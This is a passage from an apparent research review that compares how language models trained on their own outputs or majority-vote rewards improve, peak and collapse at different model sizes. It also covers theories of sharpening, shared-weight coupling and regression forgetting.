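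Shafayat and colleagues also ran the unrepaired method on Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer model twice the size of the 7B one. It was stable on the easier MATH-12K problems, but its performance collapsed on DAPO, as the 7B model's had. On the easiest third of DAPO, neither model collapsed within the same training budget. Greater size therefore did not prevent collapse, but easier problems at least delayed it. Comparing the two models can't show whether size delays the peak, because their original training also differed.

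### Entropy at 3B and 7B

If larger models lost variety in their answers more slowly, that might explain a later peak. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, measured policy entropy while training 3B and 7B coding models with Absolute Zero, which checks answers by running code. Entropy fell at both sizes. They write that the rate depended on model size, but their text doesn't specify which model lost entropy faster, so it supports neither answer.

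Besides model size, training the proposer also affected entropy. When the 3B model was not updated in its role as proposer, its entropy stayed higher than in the standard 3B run. The paper's explanation is that both roles normally update the same weights, which doubles the pressure on the model to become more certain. Giving the proposer R-Zero's target of 50% difficulty had little effect on entropy and reduced final validation accuracy by 2%.

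Even a clear difference in entropy between the two sizes would be weak evidence about collapse. Absolute Zero's code check prevents a model from earning reward by agreeing with itself on a wrong answer, and in Shafayat and colleagues' AIME runs, answers became nearly unanimous without a collapse. Chae and colleagues also compared the trained models with the original ones, giving each several attempts at a problem. The trained models did better with few attempts and the originals did slightly better with many, though the second difference was not statistically significant. This pattern would be expected from sharpening, where training moves probability towards answers the model already favours.

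## Does the order hold when models are fine-tuned on their own outputs?

The order varies between studies that fine-tune models on their own outputs, whereas R-Zero's larger models peaked later under reinforcement learning. *UCoder* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contradicts R-Zero's order most directly. Its 7B coding model did best at the sixth iteration, the 14B model at the fifth and the 32B model at the fourth.

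### Choosing programs by agreement

UCoder starts with Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models for programming. The model writes programming problems and about 100 tests for each, then samples 128 candidate solutions per problem. UCoder runs every candidate on every test and groups the candidates that pass and fail the same tests. It discards candidates that execute successfully on fewer than 80% of the tests, then keeps one program from the largest group, selecting first for high execution success and then for high probability under the model. The model trains on the selected programs, and the cycle repeats.

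Running code usually counts as an external verifier, but here the model also wrote the tests, so execution shows how a program behaves without independently checking whether that behaviour is correct. The method is therefore closer to a majority vote on behaviour than to external verification.

Wu and colleagues justify the vote with a theorem that the largest group contains only correct programs with probability at least 1 − δ − n²p^T. Here n is the number of candidates, T is the number of tests, p is the highest chance that two wrong programs give the same output on one test, and δ is the chance that too few candidates are correct. With 128 candidates and 100 tests, n²p^T is about 0.000003 if p is 0.8 and 0.44 if p is 0.9. The formula also treats agreement on each test as independent of the others, but two programs that misread the problem in the same way could agree on all 100.

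The table shows results on two Python tests, HumanEval and MBPP, and a simple average of all ten scores Wu and colleagues list for each iteration.

| Score (%) | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 7B | 77.4 | 81.7 | **84.1** | **84.1** | **84.1** | 81.7 | 83.5 |
| HumanEval, 14B | 83.5 | 85.4 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 | **87.8** | 87.2 |
| HumanEval, 32B | 86.0 | 87.8 | 86.6 | 87.8 | **89.0** | 88.4 | 88.4 |
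| MBPP, 7B | 72.0 | 72.0 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 79.1 | 83.9 | **85.2** |
| MBPP, 14B | 75.9 | **87.8** | 84.9 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| MBPP, 32B | 86.2 | **89.9** | 88.4 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| Average of ten, 7B | 44.2 | 49.2 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 50.9 | **52.3** |
| Average of ten, 14B | 50.9 | 52.5 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 51.6 | **53.8** | 53.4 |
| Average of ten, 32B | 54.4 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 54.4 | **55.9** | 54.9 | 54.9 |

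The average score peaks at iteration 6 for the 7B model, 5 for the 14B and 4 for the 32B. But of the ten separate scores, only the one from a stricter version of MBPP peaks strictly earlier at each larger size (at iterations 6, 5 and 1). On HumanEval, the 7B model peaked first, which is the reverse of the claim. On MBPP, the 14B and 32B models both peaked immediately. At iteration 4, where its average peaked, the 32B model was still slightly below its starting score on three of the ten.

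Six iterations are also too few to locate the 7B model's peak, because its sixth score was its best so far. A later 7B peak would not change the reported order. The 14B model is the greater source of doubt, because its sixth score was only 0.4 points below its best, and one more good iteration could have moved its peak to the seventh.

The 7B results also seem to contain an error. Iterations 2 and 4 have identical scores in all ten columns, and iteration 3 has exactly the starting scores in three of them. Somebody probably copied numbers into the wrong rows. The last two iterations look unaffected, but the scores leading up to them are doubtful.

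None of the three models clearly collapsed. Wu and colleagues describe what followed the peaks as "mild oscillation rather than degradation", and the averages are consistent with that. The 32B model lost about one point and then stayed level, slightly above its starting score.

### An early peak without a decline

The larger models may have peaked earlier because they had less left to learn. From the start to the best iteration, the ten-score average rose by 8.1 points at 7B, 2.9 at 14B and 1.4 at 32B. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models have knowledge they use inconsistently, so agreement-based selection has more to bring out.

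Suppose two models each achieve 30% of their remaining possible gain per iteration, but one can gain eight points in total and the other only 1.4. The first gains 2.4 points, then 1.7, 1.2 and 0.8. The second gains 0.4, then 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both keep improving, but if each measured score can be off by a point, the first model's highest score will probably come late, while the second's could easily come at almost any iteration. An experimenter who looked only at when scores peaked would conclude that the second model was less resistant to collapse, even though neither model had collapsed.

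The scores before the first iteration support this explanation. The starting models in the table had already trained on some generated data. Their scores match those of the agreement method in a separate comparison of ways to select data, so the "start" probably already includes one round of selection. On the six scores that are also available for the original Qwen2.5-Coder models, the total gain from the original model to the best iteration was similar across sizes:

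| Average of six scores (%) | Original model | Start | Best iteration | Share of gain made before the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 52.7 | 56.6 | 65.3 | 30% |
| 14B | 57.3 | 62.9 | 68.0 | 52% |
| 32B | 59.6 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 76% |

The 32B model made most of its improvement before the first counted iteration. Some of that early gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format, since the original models had not been trained to follow instructions. Either way, the larger model learned faster, but that is little evidence of how well it would withstand continued training. Measuring that would require continuing the runs until performance clearly fell at every model size.

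### Keeping only correct answers

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for five iterations on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and found that accuracy rose and then declined under both STaR and ReST-EM. Both methods keep only correct solutions, but STaR samples one solution per question and ReST-EM samples ten.

Both methods use an answer key, so false pseudo-labels cannot be the cause, although bad reasoning can still lead to a correct final answer. Zhong and colleagues blame the mix of training examples. Easy questions produce many correct solutions and hard ones produce few, so the model trains mostly on questions it can already solve. Many of the correct solutions are also rambling, and the model learns to write the same way.

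The paper's method, HSIR, addresses both problems. When a solution fails, a program checks whether the right answer appeared partway through, before the model switched to a wrong one. If so, the program cuts the text at that point and prompts the model for a final answer up to five times. This recovers correct solutions to hard questions with little extra computation. HSIR then compares the model's internal representations of the text in each correct solution and discards the most repetitive solutions. Accuracy kept improving over the same five iterations, though by less each time.

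Zhong and colleagues ran five iterations at only one model size, but ran three at 1.5B, 3B and 7B. These runs included IRPO, which pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one and trains the model to prefer the correct one. IRPO continues from the previous iteration's model, whereas STaR and ReST-EM retrain the original model on new data each time.

| MedQA accuracy (%) | Start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
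|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, 1.5B | 38.10 | 35.98 | 37.78 | **38.49** |
| STaR, 3B | 49.02 | 49.25 | **50.82** | 47.76 |
| STaR, 7B | **62.45** | 61.19 | 61.04 | 61.59 |
| ReST-EM, 1.5B | 38.10 | 41.63 | 42.81 | **45.48** |
| ReST-EM, 3B | 49.02 | 55.22 | 56.25 | **56.48** |
| ReST-EM, 7B | 62.45 | 64.18 | **65.28** | **65.28** |
| IRPO, 1.5B | 38.10 | 39.04 | 41.08 | **43.91** |
| IRPO, 3B | 49.02 | 47.99 | **49.33** | 49.10 |
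| IRPO, 7B | 62.45 | **64.26** | 63.24 | 60.57 |

Under IRPO, the 7B model peaked first, then lost 3.7 points in two iterations and finished below its starting score. The 3B model peaked second, and the 1.5B model was still improving. The order is the same as in UCoder, but here the largest model had a real decline. Zhong and colleagues trained the 7B model at one-fifth of the learning rate they used for the other two, so a more aggressive learning rate cannot explain the decline.

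They also trained models on the GSM8K word problems. Across the three methods and two tasks, the third iteration was outright best in five of six cases at 1.5B, three of six at 3B and none at 7B. This is fairly consistent evidence against a general rule that larger models last longer, but it is weaker than these counts make it look. Many of the differences are under a point, and the test's 1,273 questions give a standard error of about 1.4 points at 60% accuracy. The 7B model also had little room to improve on GSM8K, because it already scored about 90%. On that task, IRPO peaked at iteration 2 for the 1.5B model, 3 for the 3B and 2 for the 7B, which shows no order by size.

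At 1.5B, ReST-EM was still improving at the third iteration but had declined by the fifth, so a test that stops after three iterations can miss a later decline.

With HSIR, all three sizes improved at every iteration on both tasks, so no order remained. R-Diverse had the same effect on R-Zero's 4B and 8B models. Both methods change which examples the model trains on, but HSIR needs the correct answers to choose them. Zhong and colleagues also tried using majority-vote answers instead, and average accuracy was only slightly lower (68.6% compared with 69.2%), but they ran that version for one iteration, which is too short to reveal a peak.

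A model can also decline on one test while holding steady on another, so dating its peak from a single test can miss a loss. When Zhong and colleagues trained the 7B model on GSM8K with IRPO, its GSM8K score stayed near 92% from the first iteration to the third, but its MedQA score fell from 52.6% to 41.3%.

### Models that grade their own answers

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same order that R-Zero later reported, using a method they called I-SHEEP. In each iteration, a model writes about 10,000 new instructions and answers, scores its own answers for quality and for how well they follow the instructions, and keeps those above a threshold. The researchers then train the original model on the examples it kept. They used six sizes of Qwen-1.5, an older family of Alibaba models, and tested them on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit requirements such as a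 word limit.

| Strict IFEval accuracy (%) | Iteration 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8B | 15.53 | **16.27** | 13.68 | | | |
| 4B | 19.41 | **19.78** | 18.85 | | | |
| 7B | 28.47 | **30.13** | 29.21 | | | |
| 14B | 28.84 | **30.87** | 30.13 | | | |
| 32B | 33.46 | 36.04 | **36.41** | 33.83 | | |
| 72B | 35.67 | 37.34 | 41.22 | 42.14 | **44.55** | 42.33 |

The 72B model's late peak is the best-supported part of this result, because it appears on all four ways of scoring IFEval and on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the responses. The evidence for the 32B model's third-iteration peak is much weaker. The third iteration beat the second by only two of IFEval's 541 prompts, and under the more lenient scoring, the model peaked at the second iteration. There is no trend from 1.8B to 14B, an eightfold range in size.

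In I-SHEEP, Liang and colleagues stopped each run when its gains stalled, so each small model's "decline" is a single lower score. The 1.7B model in R-Zero dipped and then partly recovered, but the smaller I-SHEEP runs ended too early to show whether those models would do the same. The 72B model ran for six iterations because it was still improving. Running all six sizes for the same number of iterations would have made the comparison fairer.

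Size alone didn't guarantee the 72B model five good iterations, because its peak also moved when the training setup changed. When Liang and colleagues trained it on the combined data from all iterations so far, it scored 35.67, 39.00 and 37.52, peaking at the second iteration like most of the smaller models. When they selected answers by the probability the model assigned them, instead of by its explicit scores, it peaked at the first iteration.

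On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, the 72B model's score dropped from 7.97 out of 10 at iteration 3 to 5.45 at iteration 4, while its IFEval score kept improving. Liang and colleagues attribute the drop to the second turn. The generated data contained only single exchanges, so the model gradually lost its ability to handle a follow-up.

Scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, also give some support for an advantage at large sizes. Between the original model and the third iteration, accuracy fell from 31.2% to 12.5% at 1.8B, from 51.0% to 40.5% at 7B and from 65.9% to 59.7% at 32B, but rose from 58.1% to 62.0% at 72B. Part of that rise may reflect better formatting. The original 72B model scored lower than the original 32B model, which would be odd if the scores depended only on factual knowledge.

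Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, also used Qwen-1.5, at 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B, and found no effect of size on how long improvement lasted. Their models answered GSM8K problems and then judged each answer right or wrong after reasoning about it. The researchers measured how much this judgement helped with what they call the generation-verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model approves − accuracy of all its answers

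If 60% of a model's answers are correct but 64% of those it approves are correct, the gap is four points. Training on the approved answers should then raise accuracy by about four points, or by less if the training doesn't transfer the full improvement. When the gap reaches zero, the approved answers are no more accurate than the rest, so selecting answers this way no longer helps.

The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. In the first round, the 72B model's judgement could remove about 22% of its errors on average, compared with 14% for the 7B model and 8% for the 14B model, but the 72B model's gap did not last any more rounds. The form of the judgement mattered more than model size. When the 7B model rated how likely an answer was to be correct without reasoning first, the gap vanished after a single round.

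A gap of zero means that improvement has stopped, not that the model has collapsed. But Song and colleagues did find an early warning sign. Over successive rounds, the 7B model became more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but less likely to solve it in many, because it was settling on wrong answers to some questions. This loss of variety disappeared when outputs were filtered using the true answers. It remained when the 72B model was the judge, because even a judge ten times larger than the model it was checking approved enough wrong answers to cause it.

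The 72B model improved for five iterations in I-SHEEP but stopped improving after two or three rounds in Song and colleagues' study, and the reason is unclear. I-SHEEP generated new instructions each time and tested a broader skill, while Song and colleagues used an existing set of mathematics problems. I-SHEEP's approach would give the model more to learn, but neither study tested this explanation.

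### Training without selection

*Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested self-training without the selection step. It used the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo-2, an open family whose original training text is public. In each of three rounds, each model generated a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then continued its ordinary training on them. The model started each passage with no prompt, or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

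Average performance on six tests of knowledge and reasoning never rose above its starting level for either model size. The researchers also measured perplexity on the original training text. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

| | Start | After round 3, empty prompt | After round 3, 3 tokens | After round 3, 64 tokens |
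|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, average test score (%) | 59.9 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| 13B, average test score (%) | 65.3 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 63.6 |
| 7B, perplexity | 11.04 | 11.84 | 11.99 | 12.01 |
| 13B, perplexity | 9.61 | 10.24 | 10.07 | 10.12 |

Whether the larger model held up better depends on the measure. Its perplexity rose by 5% to 7%, compared with 7% to 9% for the smaller model, but its test scores fell more, by 1.7 to 2.2 points compared with 0.9 to 1.5. The 13B model trained with a learning rate 1.5 times as high, so these small differences may not be due to size at all.

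The one apparent improvement came with an empty prompt, when the 13B model's perplexity fell from 9.61 to 9.32 in the first round before rising. In a separate comparison, however, Nakamura and colleagues list its perplexity as 10.50 before that round and 10.60 after it, a slight deterioration. Its average test score also fell by 0.8 points in that round.

Simple filtering did not help much. The researchers generated three times as much text with the 7B model and kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. After one round, the best of these versions only matched the starting score of 59.9. By contrast, training on a billion tokens of real text from the corpus used in OLMo-2's second stage of training raised the 7B model's average to 60.6 and left the 13B model's unchanged at 65.3, so the training procedure itself did not cause most of the damage.

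Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on human-designed pipelines that bring in outside intelligence. Their experiment shows that unselected text is not enough for self-improvement at these model sizes, but it doesn't test what a good pipeline adds. The model itself produces UCoder's tests and I-SHEEP's scores, though people designed the procedures that use them.

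### Order of peaks by selection method

The order in which larger and smaller models peak in the table doesn't vary consistently with the selection method, and the methods were tested on different model families, so the effects of method and family are hard to separate. Every case where larger models peaked earlier involves Qwen2.5 models, and the one case where they peaked later involves Qwen-1.5. "Last" means the best score came at the final iteration, so the true peak may be later.

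| Experiment | How it selects outputs | Sizes | Best iteration, smallest to largest | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCoder (Wu and colleagues) | Running code, then agreement | 7B, 14B, 32B | 6 (last), 5, 4 | Larger earlier |
| STaR, MedQA (Zhong and colleagues) | Answer key | 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3 (last), 2, never above start | Larger earlier |
| STaR, GSM8K | Answer key | 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3 (last), 1, 2 | None |
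| ReST-EM, MedQA | Answer key | 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3 (last), 3 (last), tie between 2 and 3 | Unclear |
| ReST-EM, GSM8K | Answer key | 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3 (last), 3 (last), 2 | Largest earliest, by 0.2 points |
| IRPO, MedQA | Answer key, correct and incorrect pairs | 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3 (last), 2, 1 | Larger earlier |
| IRPO, GSM8K | Answer key, correct and incorrect pairs | 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 2, 3 (last), 2 | None |
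| HSIR, both tasks | Answer key, rescued solutions, less repetition | 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3 (last) at every size | None |
| STaR and ReST-EM, five iterations | Answer key | 1.5B only | Rise, then fall | No comparison |
| I-SHEEP, strict IFEval (Liang and colleagues) | Model's own scores | 1.8B, 4B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 5 | Larger later, above 14B |
| *Mind the Gap* (Song and colleagues) | Model's own right-or-wrong verdicts | 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | Gains end after 2 or 3 rounds at every size | None |
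| OLMo-2 (Nakamura and colleagues) | None | 7B, 13B | Average test score never above start | None |

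## Why does performance rise and then fall?

Performance rises because training on agreement makes a model give its most common answer more often, and that answer is right often enough to improve average accuracy. This effect, called sharpening, can by itself lead to a plateau or a mild decline, but it doesn't explain a failure as complete as the one in Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote runs.

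A collapse like that can happen only if training on one problem can make the answers to others worse. One recent theory describes how this could happen, and another shows how repeated retraining could gradually erase what a model has learned. Neither theory clearly predicts that a larger model would peak later.

### How voting sharpens a model

He et al. derive sharpening from a standard training objective, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. A larger β penalizes changes to the model more heavily.

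Suppose the majority answer to a problem has probability p before training and q afterwards. That answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0, so the average reward is simply q. Training therefore maximizes

q − β [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p).

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of the majority answer, so one full update multiplies those odds by e^(1/β), whether or not the answer is right. After k full updates, the odds are e^(k/β) times their starting value, so p approaches 1 as k grows. The probabilities of all the other answers, including the right one if it is in the minority, shrink towards zero by the same factor.

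A full update here means training on one fixed set of votes until the objective can't improve. Real training collects new votes after each gradient step. To cover this case, He et al. treat each step as moving the model some fraction of the way to the optimum. Their proof then requires that the majority answer to each problem stay the same and that the fraction stay above some fixed minimum. The theorem as stated assumes only that the majority answer's probability keeps increasing, which is too weak because a probability can increase forever and still level off at 0.7.

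If both conditions hold, the trained model ends up writing only solutions that reach the starting model's majority answer, in the same proportions relative to one another as before training.

The derivation also measures the KL penalty from the latest model at every round, which is why the gains compound. If it measured the penalty from the original model instead, the odds would grow by a factor of e^(1/β) once and then stop. With a factor of 2, an answer that started at 40% would stop at 57%.

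This matters less in practice because developers use a small β or none. The default runs by He and colleagues had no KL penalty. When they added one, they set β to 0.005, which makes e^(1/β) about 10^87. At that value, a single full update would make almost any majority answer nearly certain. The penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. The pace of sharpening in these runs must have depended mainly on the gradient steps rather than on β.

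He et al. checked their assumptions on four MATH-500 problems, training on each one separately with 1,024 sampled answers per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps.

Their ordinary runs, however, sampled only eight answers per problem. If the most common answer has a probability of 7%, eight samples will miss it more than half the time, so the problem's pseudo-label would often change from one step to the next. The assumption of a stable majority is therefore least reliable on the problems where the model is most uncertain.

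### What sharpening does to accuracy

Suppose each round doubles the odds of every majority answer. The majority answer starts with a probability of 0.4 on every problem and is right on 60% of them. On the other 40%, the right answer starts at 0.3.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the majority is right | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 1 |
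| Accuracy where the majority is wrong | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Mean accuracy | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The model gets steadily worse on two-fifths of the problems, but its mean accuracy rises toward 0.60 without ever falling. That limit is the share of problems on which the starting model's vote was right. In this example, treating each problem separately and assuming its majority answer stays fixed explains the gain and the plateau but not a collapse.

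Sharpening can produce a small fall if the model starts out confident where it is right and unsure where it is wrong. Suppose that on half the problems, the right answer has probability 0.80. On the other half, a wrong answer leads with 0.20, the right answer has 0.19, and many other answers share the rest. If each round doubles the odds of the leading answer, mean accuracy goes from 49.5% to 52.4%, 53.0%, 52.4%, 51.6% and 50.9%, and eventually settles at 50%.

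Accuracy peaks at round 2 because the problems the model is confident about soon have little room for improvement, while wrong answers on the other problems are still becoming more common. The training does not change at the peak. The model reinforces errors from the beginning, though an experimenter who saw only the scores might conclude that the method began to fail at round 2.

This kind of sharpening could explain the drop in R-Zero's two smaller models, because they lost only about two points from their peaks. The comparison is loose, since R-Zero generates new problems every round and tests the model on different ones. A much deeper fall would need another explanation, because if the majority answers stay fixed, accuracy ends at the share of problems the original vote got right.

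### Rising reward, falling accuracy

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B on the DAPO problems with majority-vote rewards, using 64 problems per step, and tested it on AMC and two years of AIME. At first, its scores on all three tests matched or exceeded those of a model trained on the true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test scores and reward accuracy fell.

They then varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem. Performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the data.

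The theorem predicts that reward will rise, but not how far accuracy can fall. Under a more aggressive setting, reward accuracy dropped below 1% in all seven models that He and colleagues tested. Once a model gives the same answer every time it attempts a problem, reward accuracy is the share of problems it answers correctly. If the original majority answers had stayed fixed, more than 99% of them would have been wrong. That is hard to believe of models that can learn from majority votes at all, so the majority answers must have changed during training.

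Training on one problem at a time rarely had this effect. He et al. trained the 1.7B model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems for 100 epochs and tracked its greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. The greedy answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the original answer more probable.

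These runs support the idea that training on a single problem mostly strengthens the model's existing preferences. However, they don't directly test the majority-vote theorem, because they rewarded solutions for high average token probability instead of for matching a majority vote.

The same experiment also showed that training on one problem can change the answer to another. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the model's most highly rewarded solution was usually wrong, and trained the model on each of them separately. Although this training reinforced errors, it corrected the model's greedy answers to two problems outside the training set. But training on those two problems directly had also corrected their answers, so they were probably easy to change.

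In a more extreme test, He and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, took the votes once, and then made 1,024 updates using only those answers and votes. The self-assigned reward reached its maximum, but accuracy on all three held-out tests dropped to zero.

The votes couldn't change during this run, so the collapse didn't require drifting pseudo-labels. Shafayat and colleagues had found that fixing the labels made training much more stable, but their model kept generating new answers. The model in this run kept training on answers from an earlier version of itself, which may explain the different result. The theorem covers only the problems in the training set, so it doesn't explain why accuracy on other problems would disappear.

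The way a model fails also depends on how its self-reward is calculated. When the reward was the probability of the whole solution, the 1.7B model learned to write very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product of the probabilities. When the reward was based on average certainty per token, the model began to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting caused a slower decline than either. All of these rewards sharpen the model, but the model can also raise each one in a different way without solving more problems.

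When He and colleagues compared model sizes under majority voting, the smaller models stayed stable for longer. Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B, and OctoThinker-3B outlasted OctoThinker-8B by about 40 steps. The sharpening theory might lead one to expect the opposite. In that theory, the accuracy of the starting model's votes determines where accuracy ends up, and its initial confidence affects how quickly it gets there. Size could matter through both, and a larger model's votes would usually be more accurate.

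### How problems can affect one another

Ding proposes that majority voting becomes unstable because all the problems share the same network weights. An update that makes 42 a more likely answer to one problem may also make 42 slightly more likely for every other problem. This shift could eventually affect the votes, which would then reinforce the shift.

In Ding's simplest model, each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are

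z = u + λv,

where u belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ measures how strongly the shared part affects each problem. With three sampled answers per vote, the average push towards + is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1),

where p is the current probability of +. The push is positive if the model already favours + and negative if it favours −.

Suppose the probability of + is 60% on half the problems and 40% on the other half. The two groups' pushes on v cancel out. Now suppose chance raises these probabilities slightly, to 65% and 45%. The first group pushes v towards + with a strength of 0.067, while the second pushes it towards − with a strength of only 0.025, so the shared shift grows.

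The shift shrinks if the model is already confident. If the two groups start at 90% confidence, a shift of the same size in log-odds leaves them with + probabilities of 92% and 12%. The first group now pushes with a strength of 0.064, and the second pushes back with 0.080. In this model, problems with a confidence below about 79% amplify a common shift, and problems above that level resist one.

Collapse therefore depends on a race. Ordinary sharpening makes each problem more confident and eventually stops the shared shift from growing, but the shift may already have changed the minority's answers by then. Ding measures the total growth of the shift, on a logarithmic scale, as

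Λ = λ²N ln(F*/F₀),

where F₀ is the strength of the push at the starting confidence and F* is its greatest possible strength, about 0.096. The number of problems N appears because each problem receives only 1/N of the updates, while the shared part receives them all.

In simulations, collapse became likely when Λ passed about 2.6. Beyond that point, the self-assigned reward rose to 0.999 and accuracy dropped from 80% to 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. The model had come to give the same answer to every problem, much as Shafayat and colleagues' language model did.

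Accuracy in these simulations shows no initial rise because Ding scored only the model's favoured answer on each problem, and ordinary sharpening doesn't change which answer the model favours. With a starting confidence of 62% and the favoured answer right on 80% of problems, a randomly sampled answer would be right only 57% of the time. Sharpening would raise that figure at first, until the shared shift began to change the favoured answers. Together, the two processes could produce the rise and the fall.

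Shafayat and colleagues' runs were more stable with frozen pseudo-labels, which also fits this theory because frozen labels prevent a shared shift from feeding back into the votes.

### Removing the shared direction

Ding tested the mechanism on a small two-layer Transformer, the type of network that language models use. The network received six digits and had to decide whether the first three added up to more than the last three. After brief training with correct answers, it scored between 82% and 92%. Ding then continued training it on majority votes alone.

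One version of the network removed the shared direction. It processed each set of digits twice, with the two halves swapped the second time, and subtracted one score from the other, so anything that raised every input's score equally cancelled out. None of its 168 runs collapsed, even when the model started out very uncertain.

Ding then put a shared direction back by adding one adjustable number to the score for every input. 132 of 168 runs collapsed when its influence was weak, and 335 of 336 collapsed when its influence was at least as strong as an update's average effect on the problem the update came from. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, because adding it left the rest of the network's couplings almost unchanged.

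A comparison with the ordinary network would be harder to interpret, because the subtraction also strengthened a protective form of coupling, in which making the model more confident on one problem makes it more confident in its existing answers to others. This is one way useful learning generalizes, and the theory predicts that enough of this coupling can prevent collapse altogether.

Another experiment showed that keeping the answers varied doesn't guarantee accuracy. Ding added a reward for using + and − equally often across each batch. When this reward was strong enough, the network no longer gave the same answer to every problem, but its accuracy still fell to about 50%. It had become confident in an arbitrary rule that happened to split the inputs evenly. The network's weights can evidently link problems in many ways, and when the reward blocked one, another replaced it.

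The theory was much less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. A simulation based on measurements of the initial network was correct for 71% of 154 combinations of settings and training-set sizes, while always predicting collapse would have been correct for 73%. The simulation ranked the runs by risk fairly well but usually underestimated the risk. One network should almost never have collapsed according to the theory's measure of initial confidence, but 17 of its 42 runs did.

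Part of the problem is that the theory treats the couplings as fixed, but they change as the network learns. Ding also didn't test any pretrained language models. Ding's experiments show that this mechanism can cause collapse in a small network with two possible answers, but they don't show that it caused the declines in R-Zero or the other experiments.

Model size could affect the strength of the shared or protective coupling, or the model's initial confidence. A larger model might start with fewer undecided problems, which would delay or prevent collapse. It might also generalize more strongly, which could help if useful knowledge spreads between problems or hurt if a shared bias does. Ding used only one size of Transformer, so the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

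### Removing noise and forgetting signal

Wu and colleagues, a different team from UCoder's, use a theory of linear regression to explain how performance can rise and then fall without votes or rewards. They first fit a model to n examples with noisy labels. In each later round, they use the latest model to label n new inputs, then fit a new model to those labels from scratch.

The model has more adjustable weights than examples, so each new set of inputs determines the weights only in some directions. The fitting method sets the weights to zero in all other directions, which means each round projects the previous weights onto the directions the new inputs cover. Errors from the noisy labels point in random directions, so they disappear quickly. Real patterns last longer if the data vary strongly along them, but each round loses a little of those too.

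In the simplest case, the real pattern lies along one direction, where the data have variance s, compared with 1 in every other direction. If p is the number of weights, let τ = p/n − 1. Each round keeps a fraction s/(s + τ) of the pattern on average. The error from forgetting after round t is

B(t) = r²s [1 − (s/(s + τ))^(t+1)]²,

where r² is the squared size of the true weights. The error from noise follows

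V(t) = V(t − 1)/(1 + τ) + τr²s^(2t+1)/(s + τ)^(2t+2),

starting from V(0) = σ²/τ + τr²s/(s + τ)², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the original labels. The extra term in each round comes from the random choice of new inputs.

The total error is B(t) + V(t), and the best stopping time is the round that makes this sum smallest:

t* = argmin over t of [B(t) + V(t)].

Wu and colleagues find this minimum numerically. With twice as many weights as examples (τ = 1), s = 25, and both r² and σ² equal to 1, the formulas give:

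| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from forgetting | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Error from noise | 1.04 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Total error | 1.07 | 0.69 | **0.62** | 0.71 | 0.91 | 1.18 |

The model does best at round 2, and by round 5 it is worse than when it started. Until the peak, each round helps more by removing noise than it hurts by causing forgetting. If the original labels are noisier, with σ² = 4, the best round moves from 2 to 3 because there is more noise to remove. A later peak can therefore mean that the model started with noisier labels, not that it was more resistant to forgetting.

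The best stopping time normally depends on quantities a developer wouldn't know, such as the size of the true weights. Wu and colleagues also give a way to estimate the error curve from the original noisy examples, without a separate test set. In their simulations, this estimate accurately located the point of lowest error. The method needs the original labels, which a language model trained only on its own votes doesn't have.

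The rise and fall also depends on the setup. If the model has no more weights than examples, each refit reproduces the previous model, so nothing improves or deteriorates. If the data vary equally in every direction, signal and noise fade at the same rate, and the error either only rises or only falls. Reusing the same inputs would also prevent further forgetting, because projecting onto the same directions again removes nothing more.

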